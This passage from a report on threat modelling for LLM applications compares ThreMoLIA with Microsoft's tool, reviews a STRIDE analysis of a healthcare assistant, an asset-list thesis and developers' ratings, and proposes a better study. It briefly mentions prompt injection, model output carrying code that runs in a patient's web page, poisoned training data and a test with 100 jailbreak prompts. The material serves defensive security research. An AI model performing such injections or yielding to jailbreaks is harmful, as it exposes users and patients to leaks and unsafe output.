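| ThreMoLIA, without extra documents | 46 | 7 |
| ThreMoLIA, two setups with extra documents, merged | 58 | Not needed |

Microsoft's tool covered all the flaws in session management and in code that runs in the browser, but none of the ten AI flaws. The best ThreMoLIA setups covered all ten, though they also had project documents that Microsoft's tool lacked. This is the best available evidence that a good diagram isn't enough when the catalogue contains nothing about LLMs. Both programs had a diagram, so the comparison doesn't show that the diagram was unimportant.

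The catalogue may not explain the whole difference either. ThreMoLIA used OpenAI's GPT-5, whose training covered plenty of security material beyond the catalogues and might have included these public applications. The researchers renamed both applications to reduce the chance that GPT-5 would recognise them. Their score doesn't penalise irrelevant threats, so it favours a program that lists more threats. They also developed ThreMoLIA themselves, and ran it three times per setup but ran Microsoft's tool once.

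### How the shape of the model changes the analysis

The diagram can still determine which part of the catalogue a team uses. In a 2025 conference paper, *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi applied STRIDE to a medical assistant with 5 external entities, 7 processes, 4 data stores and 33 data flows. They considered drawing the LLM as a data store, which would have removed spoofing and elevation of privilege from its checklist. They drew it as a process because it actively handles requests and, in their design, the healthcare provider runs it on its own machines.

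If the provider had rented the model through an API, Nagaraja and Bahsi would have drawn it as an external entity and looked mainly for spoofing and repudiation. Yet a patient could type the same text into either version, and the model could respond the same way. The analysis would still have caught some prompt injection and some leaks of patients' data, because it also covers the flow from the user to the website. But among the elements the paper works through, unsafe output appears only under the model, so drawing the model as an external entity would have removed that check. The kettle shop's level 1 diagram shows its rented model as a process, which avoids this problem.

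Nagaraja and Bahsi also give some support to the verdicts on the company's system. They started with MITRE ATLAS and added two OWASP categories that it lacked, insecure output handling and excessive agency. Adding insecure output handling let them describe an attack in which the model's answer contains code that runs in a patient's web page, without needing a new kind of diagram element. They also drew the outside repository that supplies new versions of the model, which shows that an ordinary DFD can include part of the supply chain if somebody thinks to draw it.

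However, they left out misinformation by assuming that the model's output is trustworthy, which is a strong assumption for medical advice. The paper works through only four of the 49 elements, one of each type, for lack of space. The study explains how to apply STRIDE to such a system, but it can't show how much STRIDE would miss because nobody compared the threats with known flaws or with another team's analysis.

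### What the company's developers thought

A method that finds more threats is of little use if developers won't apply it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked seven members of the company's development team to rate the three methods on seven criteria, including whether each method identified important threats, suggested clear remedies and took a reasonable amount of effort. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average rating on all seven. All three methods did worst on threats that involve people's behaviour, such as trusting a report too readily.

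This survey is limited because the seven developers hadn't used any of the methods. They had read a report on what each one does, what it found in their system and how much of the OWASP list it covered. They were therefore guessing when they rated effort, and their effectiveness ratings may partly reflect the coverage results they had just read. The experiment by Mbaka and colleagues gives another reason for caution, because students in it preferred a diagram that didn't make them more accurate.

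The developers' comments are more informative. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and doubted that the team would have noticed on its own the risk of data leaking through cloud services. Others wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to the system they already use to track their work. ADMIn's lower ratings make sense for this company, because one of ADMIn's three attack surfaces is the model and the company rents its models.

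### A completeness score of 0.93

Asset lists have had even less testing than diagrams. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrated Intel's method without measuring what it missed. Karagjaur (2025) did report a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1 in a University of Tartu master's thesis, *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*.

Karagjaur lists seven "system assets", which are the parts of an LLM system: the model, its input interface, the hardware, the software components, the supporting infrastructure, the training system and the processing system as a whole. Seven "business assets" are the things of value those parts handle, such as training data, users' input and embeddings. To test the list, Karagjaur looked for each system asset in the public code and documentation of Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. An asset scored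 1 if Mistral had a clear equivalent, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{7} \approx 0.93$$

The formula measures how much of the list exists in the system, but a security team would want to know how much of the system is on the list. If *L* is the set of listed assets and *S* is the set of assets the system really has, the two measures are roughly

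$$\frac{|L \cap S|}{|L|} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{|L \cap S|}{|S|}$$

The thesis calculates the left-hand measure. Suppose the kettle shop has 14 assets and its inventory lists seven of them. The left-hand measure is 1, a perfect score, while the right-hand measure is 0.5. The left-hand measure would still be 1 if the inventory listed only the shop's website.

Karagjaur's list of 14 assets doesn't specifically include a system prompt, a conversation memory, a log or an access token. These omissions can't lower the score, because the formula counts only what is on the list. The business assets don't affect the score either, since Karagjaur scored only the system assets.

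We can learn little about the list even from the missing half point. Karagjaur deducted it because Mistral had published tools for fine-tuning the model but no description of the original training system. Mistral must have had a training system, so the score partly measures how much the company chose to document. Karagjaur then treats threats to that system as inapplicable, which seems unsafe because poisoned training data could affect anyone who later uses the model.

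The thesis also reports a test of Mistral's model with 100 jailbreak prompts. The model gave harmful output for 78% of the applicable prompts, and for 70% with an official safety measure switched on. These results are useful for judging the model, but they would have been the same with a different asset list.

### What a decisive comparison would need

The vulnerable applications that Adamov and colleagues used are a good starting point because they give researchers an answer key that doesn't depend on one expert's opinion. Researchers would want several LLM applications with planted flaws in every OWASP category. Some flaws should follow a path, like EchoLeak, and others should involve a forgotten asset, such as a log that anyone can read. The flaws should be unpublished so that neither the participants nor an LLM could have seen them before.

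Researchers would then have to vary the diagram and the catalogue separately. Some teams would get only a written description of the application, some a plain DFD, some a DFD with notes on who can write each piece of text and what each tool may do, and some a plain DFD with an asset inventory. Half of each group would use STRIDE alone, and the other half would also use a catalogue of LLM threats such as PHANTOM-B. If adding the LLM catalogue helped just as much without a diagram, teams could skip drawing one. If the notes helped only when teams also had the LLM catalogue, teams would need both.

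The participants should be professionals who carry out the analysis themselves and are randomly assigned to groups. The people who mark the results shouldn't know which materials a team had. They should record the hours each team spent and the false threats it reported, as well as the flaws it found. False threats matter because, in the pilot by Mbaka and Tuma, students with both a DFD and an LLM accepted more real threats than students with neither, but also more than twice as many false ones.

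A study with eight groups of professionals would be expensive. Testing whether a diagram helps more with one catalogue than with another takes roughly four times as many participants as testing whether it helps at all, if the two effects are the same size. A cheaper first study could compare only two diagrams, plain and annotated, with each of the two catalogues. It could use VulnBank, which is free, if the researchers added unpublished flaws, including a few outside the customer-support chat.
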